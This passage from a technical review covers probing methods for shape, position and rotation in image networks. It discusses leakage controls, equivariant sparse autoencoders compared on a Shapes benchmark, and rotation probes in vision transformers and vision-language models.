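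The remedy is to test the probe only on images that contain exactly one C. If all four rotations are equally common, the C is at the top left in a quarter of these images, and invariant activations can't be used to tell which ones. They therefore give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and a value reliably above that must come from information about position. The same selection works for SO tasks, but SPO tasks need one more restriction. Turning the whole image doesn't change how a C's opening relates to its corner, so invariant activations can encode that the C faces the next quarter clockwise. This is true of a C at the top left that opens to the right, and that information alone can raise the AUROC of its SPO task to 0.9, even on images with only one C. For this task, the test images should contain exactly one C, and it should face the next quarter clockwise.

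### Splitting the images by orbit

If rotated copies of an image end up in both the training and test sets, even a perfect S score can be meaningless. For example, if a researcher includes all four rotations of every image and randomly assigns 80% of the pictures to the training set, more than 99% of test pictures will have at least one rotated copy in training. If the activations are invariant, that copy has the same activation vector, so a probe that looks up the single nearest neighbour will answer every S task correctly for these pictures. This would happen even if the activations were an arbitrary fingerprint of each image that encoded nothing about shape.

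Independently sampled images can still overlap with the training set, because the Shapes dataset is small when the whole image turns. With 10,000 random training images, about 46% of new images have an exact duplicate in the training set, and 91% have a duplicate or a rotated copy. If the shapes turn separately, there are far more possible images, and these figures drop to about 2% and 9%. A safe method is to write a description of each image in all four rotations, use the alphabetically first description as the name of the orbit, and split the names instead of the images. For D4, there are eight descriptions per image.

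### Holding out an orientation

Even with a clean split, a perfect S score doesn't show whether the network has one code for the C or a separate code for each of its four orientations. If a layer has four C detectors, each responding to one orientation, a linear probe can find every C by adding their responses. It then scores as well as a probe on a single detector that responds to all Cs.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by holding out a whole combination of properties, for example by fitting the probe on Cs in three orientations and testing it on Cs in the fourth. If the layer has a separate detector for each orientation, the fourth detector is inactive during training, so the probe gives it no weight and misses the test Cs. The probe does recognize them if the layer has one detector shared by all four orientations. If the layer has both kinds, a logistic probe with a penalty on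 the squared weights puts about three times as much weight on the shared detector as on each separate one, because the shared detector is active for all the training Cs. A C in the new orientation then gets about three quarters as much evidence as a C in a training orientation.

The held-out orientation must be missing from the whole training set. If the whole image is rotated, images without a C must also be left out at that rotation. Otherwise the probe could learn that images at that angle never contain a C, and it would fail for a reason unrelated to shape. Rotating each shape separately gives a cleaner test, because only the C is in a new orientation. A position can be held out in the same way, for instance by fitting a probe for the direction of a C in three quarters of the image and testing it in the fourth.

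Neuroscientists use this method too. In *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna, Rigotti and colleagues (2020) measured cross-condition generalisation performance, the score of a linear decoder under conditions absent from its training. A network of neurons can acquire such generalisation by learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a decoder learned to distinguish two contexts signalled by the colours blue and green. By the end of the animals' training, it also worked for a second pair of colours, pink and khaki.

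Scores below chance are also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell left from right on a screen using neural activity related to a person's own position. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on the position of the prey they had not chosen. The low score means that the neurons encoded the unchosen prey's position along a similar axis to the person's own, but with left and right reversed. Unrelated codes would have given a score near 0.5.

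### Random labels

Another way to test a probe is to train it on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a fixed random label and fitted a probe to predict it. They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

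For the Shapes images, a comparable control would be to pick half of the 28 pairs of shape and orientation at random and ask whether the top-left quarter contains one of them. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which here would be a table with 28 entries. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. A layer that encodes the 28 pairs cleanly makes every random choice of pairs easy to learn, and subtracting the control score would penalise that layer for encoding them well. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

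A simpler control gives each orbit its own random label. Nothing in the activations can predict the labels of new orbits, so a test score above chance suggests a leak, such as rotated copies on both sides of the split. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a similar control on sequence models. Across ten shuffles and three trained models, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where chance was 50%, and the real probes got almost everything right. Repeating the shuffle matters because control scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared two kinds of random control and found that they differed more in their spread than in their averages, so it measures each real score against the spread of the control scores.

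Shuffling the labels within groups can also preserve a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model will succeed from a given point in its reasoning. Success is more common at some positions in the chain than at others, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC. For SP(C, top left), the same control would shuffle labels only among images with the same number of Cs. A probe could then learn only the number of Cs, and its AUROC would be at most about 0.87. The gap between the real and control scores would show how much the probe gains from position.

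### Untrained networks and raw pixels

Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture alone. Lee and Kondor used this control when they moved probes from one language model to another. On a randomly initialised model, four of the five probes scored close to chance, but the one for harmful content scored an AUROC of 0.63. On a trained model from a different family, it scored 0.77, so about half of its margin over chance did not depend on training.

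A probe on the raw pixels shows how hard a task was to begin with, and the Shapes tasks may be very easy. If every shape always has the same size and place within its quarter, each quarter can look only 28 different ways. Unless these 28 pictures satisfy some linear relation, each picture has a weighted sum of pixels, plus a constant, that equals 1 for that picture and 0 for the other 27. That sum solves an SPO task. Adding such sums over orientations, quarters or both gives the number of copies of a shape, and a threshold of 0.5 on that number solves the SP, SO and S tasks respectively. A linear probe on the pixels could therefore solve all 180 tasks perfectly.

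The same is true of 256 random weighted sums of the pixels, because all the possible images together span at most 109 dimensions. A high score on a middle layer with 256 activations therefore shows that the network kept the information in a readable form, but not that the network made it readable. With photographs, by contrast, Alain and Bengio's probes for 1,000 classes failed almost completely on pixels. One could make the Shapes tasks harder in the same way by varying the size of each shape and moving it a few pixels at random within its quarter, because no single set of pixel weights would then fit every copy.

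### A network that cannot encode rotation

Nobody knows what a probe should find in most networks, so Amin built one for which the correct answer is known. He rotated images of handwritten digits by random quarter turns and trained two networks to identify the digits. One was an ordinary convolutional network with three layers, and the other applied the same kind of layers to all four rotations of each image, which makes its activations exactly equivariant under C4. Averaging these activations over the four rotations makes them exactly invariant, so the averages cannot contain any information about how the image was turned.

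He measured the number of dimensions that the activations occupy, rather than probe accuracy. He added the images one rotation class at a time and compared how fast this number grew with how fast it grew for random sets of the same sizes. The difference, called the shift, is positive if each class adds new dimensions and should be zero if rotation has no effect.

| Activations | Rotation shift, layers 1, 2 and 3 | Digit shift, layer 3 |
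|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.015, 0.092, 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Equivariant, before averaging | 0.014, 0.093, 0.096 | 0.041 |
| Equivariant, after averaging | 0.000, 0.000, −0.009 | 0.047 |

The rotation shifts fell to zero in the averaged layer, as they had to. The digit shift shows that the measure still detected structure in that layer, so the zeros don't mean it had stopped working. These figures are averages over five training runs. The rotation shifts in the third layer varied by 0.05 to 0.06 between runs, so the evidence for rotation structure before averaging is stronger in the first two layers.

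Amin also found that 97 to 99% of the variation between the average activations for the four rotations had frequency 2, meaning that it was the same after a half turn. The raw pixels had the same pattern, because pen strokes have an orientation but only a weak direction, so the networks need not have learned it.

To calibrate the probes, a researcher could train a network with the same construction on the Shapes images and run every task on its averaged layers. The activations there are the same for all four rotations of an image, so on images with exactly one C, the SP and SO probes for the C should have an AUROC of 0.5. Each SPO probe should too, if the C in every test image also has the relation between corner and opening that the task tests. If any of these probes reliably scores higher, the fault must be in the images, the split or the code.

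## Using the tasks to compare sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely has a single meaning. Networks can encode more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, so most neurons help to encode many concepts. This arrangement is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo it by rewriting an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

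$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = W_D z + b_D$$

The encoder computes the latents z, usually more of them than there are activations. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs keep most latents at zero by adding a penalty on their size to the training loss. Each column of W_D is one dictionary direction, and the matching latent is its weight in the sum. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h and uses no labels.

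Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents correspond to meaningful concepts. The Shapes tasks offer a check because the correct answers are known. Erdogan and Lucic fitted probes to the outputs of several SAEs and compared the scores.

### One shape, many latents

Suppose an SAE learned one direction for each combination of shape, orientation and quarter. It would need 28 × 4 = 112 directions, and every image would use exactly four of them. But a C at the top left that opens to the right and the same C after a quarter turn would have unrelated latents, because nothing in the training links them. To answer S(C), a probe would have to combine 16 latents, one for each orientation in each quarter. Under D4, a shape without a mirror line has eight appearances, so a probe for that shape would have to combine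 32 latents.

An SAE that treated rotation separately could describe the upright version of the picture with 8 × 4 = 32 directions and record the rotation once. S(C) would then need only four latents under either group.

A related problem occurs in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. Similarly, a latent in an image model may detect a shape in only one orientation.

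### How the equivariant SAE works

Erdogan and Lucic's equivariant SAE processes an activation vector in three steps. The encoder first computes latents that are meant to be the same for all four rotations of an image. The dictionary then turns them into a canonical reconstruction, an estimate of the activations for one fixed version of the image, such as the upright one. Finally, the SAE multiplies this reconstruction p times by M, the matrix fitted beforehand to predict the effect of a quarter turn, where p is the number of quarter turns in the input:

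$$\hat h = M^p\,(W_D z + b_D)$$

For example, if the upright picture has a C at the top left that opens to the right, the first two steps produce the activations for that picture. If the input was turned once, multiplying by M should give the activations for a C at the bottom left that opens upwards. M can also be applied to a single dictionary direction, which stays the same if its feature is invariant and changes if the feature turns with the image.

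The encoder has two layers with a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) between them. A linear encoder would be severely limited, because an invariant weighted sum of equivariant activations can use only the fixed subspace (the part of the activations that rotations leave unchanged).

The training loss has three versions. The canonical loss trains the SAE to produce the canonical activations from every rotated copy of an image. The other two add a penalty for differences between rotated copies, one in the latents and the other in the reconstructions before M is applied.

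### Group crosscoders

An earlier method gives every latent a separate direction for each transformation. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained such a dictionary on a layer of InceptionV1, using 16 rotations and 16 reflections. The encoder takes only the activations for the untransformed image. The decoder uses the resulting latents to predict the activations for all 32 versions, so each latent's dictionary vector has 32 blocks.

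The blocks show a latent's symmetry. A line detector's block for the original image matches its block for a half turn, while a curve detector's matches no other rotation. Rearranging the blocks rotates the feature. To test whether two latents are rotated or reflected copies of each other, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one in every way the group allows and took the highest cosine similarity with the other.

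With this similarity measure, the latents formed clear clusters that largely matched known families of features, such as curves and corners. The clusters from an ordinary SAE were less distinct. But Gorton compared the ordinary latents by plain cosine similarity, which doesn't detect rotated copies, so part of the difference may come from the measure.

A group crosscoder doesn't reduce the number of latents the way an invariant encoder does. A curve in a new orientation can still activate a different latent, and the researcher finds the relationship between the latents afterwards. With 256 activations and four rotations, the blocks give each latent 1,024 decoder weights. An equivariant SAE needs 256 for each latent, plus 65,536 for M, so it is smaller once there are more than 85 latents.

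### What Erdogan and Lucic compared

On the Shapes images, they compared the equivariant SAEs with an ordinary TopK SAE and an archetypal SAE. The archetypal SAE's dictionary directions must be weighted averages of real activations or of the centres of activation clusters. Each SAE also had a wide version with a larger dictionary. They tested group crosscoders on a toy model.

The original version of the paper, from November 2025, gave the equivariant SAE a two-layer encoder and the ordinary SAE a linear one, so a higher score for the equivariant SAE could have come from its stronger encoder. In the extended version, all the SAEs have two-layer encoders.

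Before fitting a probe, they limit how much of the SAE's output it can use. The usual filter, which Kantamneni and colleagues also used, averages each latent over the yes images and over the no images, then keeps the latents whose two averages differ most. The truncation length is the number of values kept. A short length tests whether an SAE has concentrated the relevant information in a few values.

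The table gives F1 scores for a truncation length of 16 and SAEs with eight active latents, averaged over three base networks and three training runs. The equivariant SAE is the version with the canonical loss.

| Group | Tasks | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Archetypal | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | S | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.869 |
| C4 | SO | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.891 |
| C4 | SP | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.437 | 0.665 |
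| C4 | SPO | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.517 | 0.736 |
| D4 | S | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| D4 | SO | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.507 | 0.824 |
| D4 | SP | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.454 | 0.582 |
| D4 | SPO | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.315 | 0.597 |

Erdogan and Lucic also tried four active latents and four shorter truncation lengths, giving 80 comparisons in total across the two groups and four families. The best equivariant SAE beat the best baseline in 79 of them. The exception is SP under D4 in the table, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant SAE scored 0.599. Their statement that equivariant SAEs consistently did better on all tasks is therefore slightly too strong.

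These probes used the reconstructions after multiplication by M. In the November 2025 experiments, probes on the invariant latents themselves did worse on the SP, SO and SPO tasks, so the high scores on these tasks depend on the last step of the method.

### Where the rotation comes from

The equivariant SAE can rebuild the activations for a rotated picture only if something determines p, the number of times to apply M. The latents can't determine p, because training makes them the same for every rotation. In the architecture that Erdogan and Lucic describe, the encoder outputs only the latents, and neither the dictionary nor M computes a rotation. So p must come from outside the SAE, most obviously from the program that rotated the pictures. In that case, the reconstruction passes the true rotation on to the probe.

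The scores fit this explanation. When the whole image turns, a probe that has access to the rotation can solve the SO tasks by combining the rotation with the answer to the S task, so its SO and S scores should be about equal. The table shows the D4 scores at each truncation length.

| D4, eight active latents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, S | 0.326 | 0.459 | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.836 |
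| Ordinary, SO | 0.045 | 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.521 | 0.551 |
| Equivariant, S | 0.460 | 0.621 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Equivariant, SO | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.731 | 0.810 | 0.824 |

The equivariant SAE's scores on the S and SO tasks differ by at most 0.04 at every length, even length 1, under both D4 and C4. The ordinary SAE's probes have to extract the orientation from the values they are given, and under D4 they score lower on the SO tasks than the equivariant SAE's probes at every length.

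Information about the rotation can greatly improve a probe's score on SO and SPO tasks, even without any information about shapes. On SO tasks, a probe that predicted positive whenever the rotation was right would get an F1 score of 0.59, compared with an average of 0.21 for always predicting positive. On SPO tasks, the score would rise from 0.07 to 0.22. On SP tasks, the rotation alone doesn't help, and the score would stay at 0.22.

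A fair comparison would give the transformation to every probe. An ordinary SAE's probes could then answer SO tasks by combining their S answers with the transformation, and SPO tasks by combining their SP answers with it. The third column below shows the scores this would give the wide ordinary SAE under D4, estimated from the published scores on the assumption that the S and SP probes are about equally accurate for every rotation and reflection.

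| D4 tasks | Ordinary, wide | Same, with the transformation supplied | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| SO | 0.553 | about 0.85 | 0.824 |
| SP | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| SPO | 0.445 | about 0.64 | 0.597 |

The equivariant SAE's large advantage under D4 disappears, except for a lead of 0.008 on the S tasks, which is well within the stated errors of 0.015 and 0.018. Under C4, the equivariant SAE is still ahead in all four families after the same calculation, by 0.04 to 0.07. The C4 results are therefore better evidence for the method than the more striking D4 results.

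The equivariant SAE could also infer the rotation. It would multiply the canonical reconstruction by M zero, one, two and three times, compare each result with the actual activations, and keep the closest. Its score would then reflect errors in inferring the rotation, and the method would work on images without recorded rotations.

### Why SP tasks score below SPO tasks

Under C4, every SAE in the first table scores higher on SPO tasks than on SP tasks. This is surprising because F1 is usually higher on tasks with more yes cases.

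The low SP scores can't be due to missing information about position, because the SPO answers determine the SP answers. Suppose a combined probe outputs yes for SP(C, top left) whenever at least one of the four SPO probes outputs yes. It has at least as many true positives as the four probes together, and no more false positives, so its F1 score is at least as high as the F1 score from their pooled counts.

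However, the combined probe has an advantage over the single SP probe that Erdogan and Lucic fitted. Each of the four SPO probes has its own 16 values, so together they can use up to 64, while the SP probe has only 16. The SP probe also has to learn four rules at once. With an equivariant SAE, an SPO task for a C involves one quarter of the upright picture and one rotation, and the matching SP task combines four such pairs.

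The filter makes this harder. An ideal latent might be active when the upright picture has a C at the top left. For a matching SPO task, it is active in all the yes images and 10% of the no images, a difference of 0.90. For a matching SP task, it is active in 34% of the yes images and 9% of the no images, a difference of only 0.25. If the latents are noisy, the filter may select less useful ones.

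Under D4, the ordinary SAEs have the opposite order, with SP above SPO. The orientation labels may be one reason, since a label may cover both a shape and its mirror image. An SP task ignores orientation, so the choice of these labels doesn't affect it.

### A toy model, galaxies and blood cells

Erdogan and Lucic's toy model generates activations from known directions that come in orbits. They could therefore compare the learned dictionary with the true one, and test how well the best one or four latents detect each true feature. With orbits of 8, 16 and 32 directions, equivariant SAEs did better on both tests than the ordinary, archetypal and group-crosscoder baselines, although their reconstructions were worse. They also used far fewer parameters than the wide baselines and the crosscoder.

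This result depends partly on how the toy model was built. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. The toy data have exactly the structure that an equivariant SAE assumes. The result shows that the method can exploit this structure when it exists, but does not show how often trained networks have it.

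In a further test with orbits of four, Erdogan and Lucic broke one of the method's assumptions by picking the canonical member of each orbit at random, and performance fell only slightly. The number of latents had a larger effect. With the canonical loss, the F1 score for detecting a feature from one latent was 0.620 for an SAE with 16 latents and 0.340 for one with 32, though their reconstruction errors were almost the same (0.097 and 0.098).

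The tests on photographs used two large pretrained networks. The galaxy network was trained on more than a million images, and the SAEs processed the activations at each position of its middle layer separately. The blood-cell network was trained on over 380,000 images of single cells, and the SAEs processed one vector summarising each whole image. Logistic probes then sorted the galaxies into 4 classes and the cells into 18.

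Erdogan and Lucic report that the equivariant SAE also has more useful features and worse reconstructions on the photographs. Turning a galaxy or a cell doesn't change its class, so knowing the rotation doesn't directly help a probe predict these labels. That makes the photographs a cleaner test than the SO and SPO tasks. They resemble the S tasks, where the equivariant SAE had a modest lead on the Shapes images.

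### Can a worse reconstruction be more useful?

Erdogan and Lucic conclude that under symmetries, reconstruction quality can be "inversely correlated" with the usefulness of features. This could happen because an equivariant SAE has to pass its reconstruction through M, so any error in M adds to the reconstruction error for rotated images. M is only a rough fit for the galaxy network, but the resulting error needn't affect predictions of a label that is the same for every rotation.

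In the toy model, for example, increasing the number of latents from 16 to 32 in SAEs with the latent penalty lowered the reconstruction error slightly, from 0.095 to 0.093. But the F1 score for detecting a feature from one latent fell from 0.729 to 0.445. The extra latents probably helped rebuild the activations by sharing features that a single latent had detected before.

Within one design, though, reconstruction and task scores often improve together. Doubling the number of active latents from four to eight lets an ordinary SAE use more directions to reconstruct each vector. At truncation length 16, it also raised the C4 scores from 0.711 to 0.824 on S tasks and from 0.381 to 0.629 on SP tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes for language models, while dictionary size mattered little.

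They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Researchers had often used reconstruction loss to judge such designs. This result supports the claim that reconstruction loss is a poor guide for choosing between SAEs of different designs, which is a narrower claim than an inverse correlation.

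### How reliable are SAE probing scores?

The Shapes tables compare SAEs only with each other. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help at all, using 113 yes/no datasets for language models. For each dataset, they used validation scores to pick the best of five kinds of probe on the original activations, then picked again with SAE probes added. They picked SAE probes for 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also failed to help with scarce training data or unequal classes, and did worse than ordinary logistic probes with corrupted labels. Adding a column for probes on the original activations to the Shapes tables would show how much information the SAEs lose.

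Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how an extra input can distort a comparison. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token (word or word piece) of a text. The share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. Supplying the rotation to only one kind of SAE can distort a comparison between SAEs in the same way.

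Random variation is another problem. Chanin (2026) audited the standard tests for language-model SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that the one based on the 113 datasets was the most reliable. Over five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds, the test's accuracy with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.009 for an older test that uses five datasets.

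Repeating a test on one SAE doesn't show how much the result depends on that SAE's training run, so Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. On only seven of 34 measures were the differences between variants clearly larger than the noise between seeds, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The test on 113 datasets was among the seven when its probes used one or five latents. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

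Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but that doesn't mean it measures the right thing. Chanin checked some of the other measures on synthetic activations with known directions. For single features within the SAE's capacity, the rank correlation between the accuracy of sparse probes and how closely the dictionary matched the true directions was 0.70 with one latent, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with 16. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

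Long truncation lengths may therefore hide differences between SAEs on easy tasks. On the Shapes S tasks under C4, the equivariant SAE scored 0.070 higher than the ordinary one at length 4 and 0.045 higher at length 16. The results also don't show which of the three equivariant losses is best, because their S scores at length 16 were 0.869, 0.868 and 0.872, each with a stated error of 0.015.

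## What probes find in image models and in visual cortex

### Mental rotation in vision transformers

In a mental-rotation test, a person sees two pictures of unfamiliar figures built from cubes and decides whether they show the same figure from two angles or a figure and its mirror image. The psychologists Shepard and Metzler introduced the test in 1971. People take longer to answer when the angle between the two views is larger.

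In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for four families of pretrained vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch in every layer. The supervised family, called ViT like the architecture, learned to sort photographs into categories. CLIP learned to match images with captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned, without labels or captions, to give similar outputs for differently cropped and distorted copies of an image.

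Each of the seven datasets had 20,000 pairs of pictures. Half the pairs contained a mirror image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Two datasets showed cube figures, one with both views from the same height and the other with unrestricted views. Three showed rotated strings of characters (common words, random letters and invented symbols), and two showed fruit on a table from different camera heights. For every layer, Mason and colleagues averaged the patch vectors into one vector per picture. A small non-linear network reduced each vector to 128 numbers, and a logistic classifier used the absolute differences between the two reduced vectors to predict whether the pair contained a mirror image.

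The paper plots accuracy by layer. On the cubes seen from one height, every model beat chance in at least one layer. The two smaller ViTs did best in early layers, the largest ViT was weak throughout, and the CLIP and DINO models did best in the middle layers. On these cubes and on the fruit, most models lost the ability towards the last layer, but DINOv3 largely kept it. On the text, only CLIP and DINOv3 still succeeded in the last layers. Every model failed on the cubes with unrestricted views except the largest DINOv3, which succeeded only around layer 18. Accuracy also fell as the two views differed more in height, and as the pieces of fruit hid more of one another.

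Mason and colleagues suggest that the supervised ViTs did worse because sorting photographs into categories rewards invariance. This is plausible, but the families also differed in their training data, and DINOv3 had learned from about 1.7 billion images. Mirrored training images can't explain the gap, because both the ViT and the DINO models had trained on them. *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings* (2023) found a similar gap for other changes to an image. It described probes that predict which of dozens of transformations a picture has undergone, such as blurring, recolouring or a change of artistic style. Networks like CLIP retained more of this information than a supervised baseline. The abstract calls these embeddings equivariant, but a probe that recognises blur shows only that blur changes the activations, not that it changes them predictably.

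The mental-rotation scores call for similar caution, because the task can be solved without information about pose (the direction from which one sees an object), although Mason and colleagues argue that it requires this information. A vector that was the same for every view of a figure, and different for its mirror image, would solve the task perfectly. No rotation turns an F into a backward F, so rotation-invariant activations can still tell the two apart. A better sign of pose information is Mason and colleagues' plot of the activations for one cube figure as it turned through 360°. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3, the activations traced a smooth loop in order of angle, which they didn't do in layer 3.

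The cube scores may also be somewhat too high. The paper describes balancing the two answers in each split but doesn't mention keeping all pictures of a figure in the same split. Each figure has only five to nine cubes, so some figures probably recur, and the probe could learn them individually.

### Finding the nearest view

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested pose more directly, without training a probe. It rendered each of 125 objects from 162 known directions, then compared the patch vectors of a new picture of an object with those of the object's 162 renderings and ranked the renderings by similarity. If the network encodes pose, the top-ranked renderings should show the object from nearly the same direction as the new picture.

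A rendering's relevance is 1 minus its angular error divided by 180°, with allowance for the object's symmetries. The score, nDCG@5, adds the relevances of the top five renderings, giving more weight to those ranked higher, and divides by the best possible sum. It has no fixed chance level, and a random ranking scores well above zero because even a rendering that is 90° off has a relevance of 0.5.

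The table gives the last-layer scores for six of the ten model families. They include a smoothing step that mixes the scores of renderings with neighbouring poses, which raises the average by 0.01 to 0.015.

| Family | Training | Rendered pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | matching distorted copies | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | matching distorted copies | 0.912 | 0.692 |
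| CLIP | matching captions | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Supervised ViT | naming categories | 0.841 | 0.571 |
| DeiT III | naming categories | 0.879 | 0.524 |

The supervised families did worst on photographs, which agrees with the mental-rotation results. Before smoothing, 44% of the top five renderings were more than 90° off when the query was a photograph, compared with 8% when it was a rendering. Objects with symmetries lost less accuracy, partly because several renderings count as correct for them.

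Yeasmin and colleagues tested 31 models at four depths each. With rendered queries, 22 models scored highest a little before the middle of the network. With photographs, 18 scored highest either about 70% of the way through or in the last layer, perhaps because deeper layers respond less to lighting and background. Model size made little difference. The smallest DINOv3 model scored 0.777 on photographs at its best depth, and a DINOv2 model with 50 times as many weights scored 0.771, a difference well within the noise.

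The ranking of the models also depends on the objects. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) describes probes that predict continuous angles, scored by R², where chance is 0. For household objects, all the networks scored about 0.70. For human heads, DINOv3 scored 0.61, DINOv2 scored 0.53, and SigLIP 2, another network trained on captions, scored 0.46. The probes predicted nodding with an R² of 0.95, but sideways tilt with an R² of only 0.17.

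### Rotation and position in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network, its vision encoder, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled probes of rotation in such models. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, after removing products whose symmetry made their direction ambiguous. Each example is a pair of photographs of one product, 0° to 180° apart. The probes' tasks were to detect whether the product had turned, to place the angle in one of three ranges, or to pick it from nine values.

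Wang and colleagues averaged the patch vectors of each photograph at layer 8, layer 16 and the last layer of the encoders of three open models. They fitted a linear classifier to the absolute difference between the averages for two photographs, and tested it only on products that weren't in its training data. Their score is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The pairs with no rotation, however, are the same photograph twice, so their activations are identical. The last column of the table gives the calculated best score for a probe that could detect only identical activations. It would recognise the 0° pairs and give one fixed answer for all the others.

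| Task | Probe score, averaged over layers | Best score from detecting identical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Has it turned? | 98.0 to 98.6 | 100 |
| Three ranges | 28.0 to 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Nine angles | 15.0 to 20.1 | 12.5 |

The near-perfect scores on the first task are therefore almost no evidence about rotation. The scores on the three ranges are better evidence. At layer 8 the three encoders scored 28.4, 35.8 and 38.9. With 243 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so at least two of the encoders clearly encode something about the size of the angle. When the training labels were shuffled, the scores fell slightly below chance. On the nine angles, the probes recovered little beyond whether the photographs were identical.

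Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, report far greater precision. Their linear probes recovered the angle of a picture rotated within its own plane with an average error below 3°. In one experiment, they pasted a circular patch onto a background and rotated it through 360° in 1° steps, where a constant guess would be off by 90° on average. But they fitted a separate probe for each picture and randomly assigned 80% of its rotations to training, so most test rotations were only 1° from a training rotation. The activations must change smoothly as a picture turns, but these results don't show whether one probe would work for several pictures.

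Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, compared several properties using simulated driving pictures that were identical except for one property. They trained linear probes at every layer of six small models. The probes detected the presence of an object well from the middle of the vision encoder to the end of the language model. Whether the object faced left or right was much harder to detect, with guessing giving 50%. None of the models had a single direction in activation space for which way the object faced. At short distances, the layout of the patch vectors sometimes still revealed it, but this signal faded quickly with distance.

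A position probe can detect either an object's place in the image or its place in a row of objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two, using linear probes on two vision encoders to label coloured squares as left, middle or right, with a chance level of one third. Two layouts had a square at the same place in the image but with a different rank in the row. The probes learned the right label for each layout, increasingly well in deeper layers, so the encoders do represent order. But a probe fitted on one layout misclassified the square at that place in the other, so it had also relied on absolute position.

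The language model may then rebuild part of the spatial layout. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained linear classifiers at each layer to recover each patch vector's original position in the image. They conclude that only residual signals of position reach the language model, which uses them, together with strong signals at the corners, to infer an approximate grid. The classifiers recover a patch's position, whatever the patch contains. An SP task would also require the network to link that position to a shape.

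### Half turns and full turns

Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer (2025), in *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory*, tested whether networks distinguish an upright object from an upside-down one. They showed rotated pictures of everyday objects to six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They measured how different the activations were for every pair of orientations, without training a probe, and correlated these differences with two ideal patterns.

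Orientations half a turn apart count as identical in the 180° pattern, as they are for a plain bar, and as different as possible in the 360° pattern. The two patterns correspond to frequencies 2 and 1, respectively, in the earlier analysis of orientation tasks. A correlation of 0 means no match with a pattern.

When Bauer and colleagues compared orientations of the same object, early and middle layers followed the 180° pattern. The 360° pattern appeared only weakly, and only in the deepest layers. This order makes sense if early layers mainly detect edges, because an edge has the same orientation after a half turn. When they compared different objects, the match with the 180° pattern was much weaker, though still significant, and no layer significantly matched the 360° pattern. The method therefore detected no general code for "upside down" in the models. Forty people who had to remember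 and reproduce the orientation of objects followed the 360° pattern.

The models' activations were biased towards horizontal and vertical, whereas people had the opposite bias and remembered orientations as slightly further from horizontal and vertical than they were.

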